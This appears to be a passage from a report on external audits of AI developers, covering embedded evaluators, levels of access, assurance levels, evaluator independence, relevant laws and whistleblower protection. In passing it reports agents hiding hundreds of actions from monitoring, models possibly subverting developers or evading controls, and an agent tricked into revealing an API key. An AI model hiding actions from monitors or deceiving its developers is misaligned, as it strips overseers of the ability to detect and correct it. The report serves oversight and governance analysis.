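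The work that OpenAI did agree to could still be valuable. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are specific enough for Apollo to find evidence against them. For example, it can check the claim about training by looking for episodes in which a model was rewarded for deceiving a person or evading a control.

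The claim about internal use is harder to confirm. OpenAI will give Apollo access to its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, but a monitor can flag only actions visible to it. The July pilot found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. A lack of flags from before this gap was fixed is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. Apollo could plant harmless fake attempts and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 90 of 100, Apollo can estimate how many similar attempts the monitor has missed, though a real attempt might be better hidden than the planted ones.

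If the developer helps to choose which claims are checked, it will prefer those it expects to pass, and better access can't fix that. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic's chief executive had put that task first when he proposed embedded evaluators in September. Favourable reports could give readers the impression that OpenAI as a whole had passed, when the evaluators had looked at four parts of it.

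### How much access an audit needs

More access helps with some questions more than others. In their experiments on access, queries and computing power, Goyal and colleagues also plotted which combinations gave equally good results. The developer could keep its secrets by offering the evaluator more queries instead of more access, except where no number of queries made up for a lack of access.

This kind of exchange was possible in their fairness audits but not in detecting swapped answers. The results support matching the level of access to the question, rather than demanding full access every time. They also weaken the claims that a competent evaluator never needs more than an interface and that an evaluator with full access needs nothing else.

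These experiments are a poor guide to embedded evaluation. The researchers trained their detectors on known right answers, which a real evaluator doesn't have. They also measured how well particular detectors performed, so a better method might need fewer resources. Most importantly, they varied access to the model's calculations but not to documents, logs or staff. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending the method to documents and logs, but no number of queries seems likely to replace a conversation with the engineer who switched off a filter.

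Several limits combined in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers had little time, had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. An extra month with the transcripts would have helped them understand what the agents did, but it would not have let them rerun the situation with small changes to find out why.

Even with good access, evaluators have limited time and staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a leading AI developer and that "something goes unreviewed". Krell's company sells security services, but his point about the volume of work is fair.

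How serious this is depends on what the evaluators are looking for. Suppose a developer has a million internal records and the evaluators read 3,000 chosen at random, which would take six people a week at 100 records a day each. If 1 record in 1,000 shows a certain fault, they have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A small team can therefore check whether a routine safeguard usually works. But if a single memo contains the crucial warning, their chance of finding it this way is 0.3%. They would need to search all the records or have an employee tell them where to look, which is why access to Slack and private interviews matters.

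### Levels of assurance

A customer who reads that an evaluator "assessed" a model can't tell whether this involved four days of prompting or four months of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. The levels describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is, so a dangerous company could receive a very thorough audit.

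- At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of practice at the time, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. They recommend it as a starting point for all leading developers.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
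- AAL-3 requires auditors to take still less for granted. It was not yet technically or organisationally feasible when they wrote in January 2026.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It was not feasible either.

METR's access at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, because its staff can examine internal systems and talk to employees. It is well short of AAL-4, since METR would have trouble ruling out determined deception by a company that controls the computers, withholds some categories of information and can end the arrangement. The work can still be useful, because careless mistakes and wishful thinking are probably much more common than elaborate fraud.

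Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. A report on a model's safeguards might state that it applies only until the developer changes the filters or gives the model a new tool. Automated checks could detect such changes, while auditors could less often review things that change more slowly, such as how the company makes decisions. This would stop a developer from advertising an old result for a system that has since changed. GovAI similarly recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

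Audit levels could become a proxy. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the developers they buy from, and insurance to encourage audits. Both measures would give developers a strong reason to take part, but also a reason to choose the easiest audit that qualifies. If a buyer accepts any AAL-1 audit, a developer gains nothing from answering the harder questions at AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing might become a "checkbox exercise", and propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the American regulator of accounting firms, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to set their own measures and protect their criteria from gaming.

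An auditor of auditors would reduce gaming only if it repeated some of their work. If it checked only that each report had the right headings and signatures, auditors would game the check too, by putting their effort into paperwork.

### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks much of this talk of verification comes too early, because developers' claims about loss of control are too vague and there is no settled method for measuring the risk. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but would not have to accept their judgement on difficult questions.

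She gives three reasons. Developers could learn from one another's safety work in enough detail to repeat it, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the companies, who would gain less than employees do from going faster, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only "the risk is low", readers can't tell whether the evaluator did excellent work or is too friendly with the company.

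Publishing the evidence behind an audit is a good answer to the problem of developers optimising to pass it. A developer can aim for a favourable verdict, but published evidence lets other people ask questions that neither the developer nor the evaluator had considered. If the data from Anthropic's staff survey had been published, for example, any outside statistician could have found the miscounted answer.

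The developers reply that the evidence is often what they most need to protect. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic made this argument when he defended the redactions to METR's autumn report. Reuters quotes a person familiar with past dealings as saying that information relevant to a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property.

Cotra accepts that redactions will limit what evaluators can publish. Even METR's report on Hugging Face, which she regards as close to her ideal, described its methods without including the prompts or code behind the AI analysis. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who bears the burden of proof. If the evaluator has to justify each publication, the developer can block publication by doing nothing. Much more evidence should reach the public if the developer instead has to show what harm a specific passage would do.

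The argument for secrecy is stronger for technical recipes than for evidence of failure. Knowing how many times a monitor missed a planted attack, or how a badly designed survey was worded, would rarely help a competitor build a better model. If evidence is too dangerous to publish, a second evaluator could read it and publish a separate judgement. That would not meet Cotra's standard, but it would be better than relying on one organisation.

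### The costs of closeness

Every evaluator that holds sensitive information is another place someone could steal it from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in August. The first began in March, when a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server through an app that an AI had largely written. A flaw silently disabled the login check. An attacker got an agent to reveal a key to METR's account for public models and used the key for three weeks, consuming free credits worth about $600,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that METR had trouble telling the attacker's usage from its own, because its researchers also use models heavily.

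The other incident, in May, came closer to what developers fear. Attackers who may have wanted access to leading models probed METR's systems. One public tool had a bug that could have exposed unpublished evaluation data, and someone had accidentally loaded sensitive model data into the tool's database. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no evidence that the attackers had discovered it. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either incident, but it was partly lucky in May.

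Embedding can reduce this risk because the evaluators work on the developer's machines and the data stays where it is. METR also separates its projects, so its researchers who work with Anthropic on other matters can't see what the embedded team sees. But this separation means a METR researcher who notices a pattern at one company may be unable to ask a colleague whether another company has it too. METR also tells its staff not to use non-public information to comment on developers outside official publications, so the public hears little from evaluators between reports.

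People who share an office with a company's staff for months may come to see things as the staff do. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accounting rules would require many METR staff to withdraw from an audit.

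METR's record counts against the strongest version of this criticism. It publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports in May and again in November, and an evaluator that had stopped being critical would probably have kept quiet. But readers can't tell whether familiarity softened any of its criticisms, and METR's choices about the *Frontier Risk Report* show that relationships do affect the text. Rotating staff between companies would help, but embedded evaluators would lose some of the knowledge that makes them useful.

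Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't dismiss its examiners over a bad report, and their regulator can order it to change. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. GovAI wants clear routes for escalating serious findings. Without a law, evaluators can take such findings to the company's board or the press, but not to anyone who can stop a training run.

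### What the law compels

Some governments now have powers over developers, though most of the rules concern disclosure. The table covers three laws and, for comparison, the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | Who chooses the evaluator | Compelled access | Compelled publication | Maximum penalty |
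|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, when it orders an evaluation | Documents and the model itself, including source code | A summary of the training data | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | None for evaluators; some reports go to the state | A safety framework and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
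| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, if it uses one | None for evaluators; some reports go to the state | A safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | The developer | None | None | None |

The European Commission has the strongest power to get information. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate a serious risk, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. This removes the developer's control over who tests and what they ask, as the Gujarat experiment did for factories. The developer also risks a fine if it refuses the experts access to the model or supplies misleading information.

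The public may learn little from such an evaluation, because the Commission must protect trade secrets and the Act doesn't require developers to publish their safety tests. Evaluators acting for the Commission also need the skill and time to use their access well. For routine compliance, many developers follow a voluntary code of practice that generally calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models. Under the code, the developer again picks the evaluator, and getting a satisfactory report could become just another requirement to meet.

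California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but SB 53 doesn't require them to hire any. A developer takes a legal risk each time it falls short of a precise framework. Violations of a vague one are hard to catch, so SB 53 may reward the vagueness that Cotra complains about.

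Other parts of SB 53 are harder to game. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which covers even models never released to customers. The law bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk as well as false ones. That could in principle apply to a company that publishes a true but unrepresentative sentence, although a court would have to decide when cautious wording becomes misleading.

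The duty to report "critical safety incidents" is narrow. Goyal and colleagues write that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger it because the attack took place during an evaluation, and the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside one. Such a definition can give developers an incentive to classify incidents in their own favour, as English ambulance services had with category A calls. New York's law requires a report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents, but a shorter deadline doesn't help if an incident falls outside the definition.

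Whether these duties change behaviour depends partly on the penalties. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught breaking a rule. The EU's maximum fine would be €600 million, so the expected fine is at most €60 million. In California, at the same odds, the expected fine for a single violation is at most $100,000, far less than the revenue from launching a leading model a week earlier. Bad publicity and lawsuits may deter a company more than the fine.

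California also sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations. A lawsuit usually lets the state demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which no evaluator can do. However, a lawsuit tends to come after the harm, and the threat of one may discourage staff from writing down their doubts.

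The White House accord carries no penalty, so it depends on the companies' goodwill. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI linked its November agreements to it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what becomes public. A company could satisfy the accord by having a friendly auditor examine a narrow question, and could then accurately call itself independently audited.

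Two Californian bills drafted in 2025 took different approaches to auditors. One of them, SB 813, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm. The certificate would have been a proxy for safety that developers had a strong reason to optimise for, because it would have reduced their liability whether or not the model was safe. Certifiers would also have competed for developers' business, as credit rating agencies compete for issuers' business. The attorney general could have withdrawn a certifier's approval, but this would have helped only if someone noticed that the certifier had become lenient.

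AB 1405, a more modest bill, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register would not give evaluators access to developers, but it would make it harder for a bad auditor to start again with new clients. Goyal and colleagues also mention federal bills that would require audits of leading developers. Such a requirement would be worth little if the developer could choose the auditor, the question and the evidence.

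### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees have much of the knowledge that evaluators spend months trying to get. They know which tests the company cancelled and which warnings a manager ignored. A developer cannot prepare for their disclosures the way it prepares for an audit. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. A developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that their report contributed to a dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let employees report anonymously through an internal channel. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

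SB 53 may not protect an engineer in another department who sees a problem. It protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues within the company, but not to private evaluators such as METR. An employee who takes the same concern to an embedded evaluator may therefore have to rely on the company's goodwill or on other employment law. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals was partly about what staff could tell such evaluators.

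Whistleblowers can be wrong, and some have grudges. They also see only part of the company, so a sincere report may misinterpret an incident that someone else has already dealt with. Evaluators could use their access to check a report against the records before anyone makes it public. Employees would need to be able to approach them without the company's permission. Legislators could add accredited evaluators to the list of protected recipients and require them to keep trade secrets confidential, but would first need a body to decide who is accredited.
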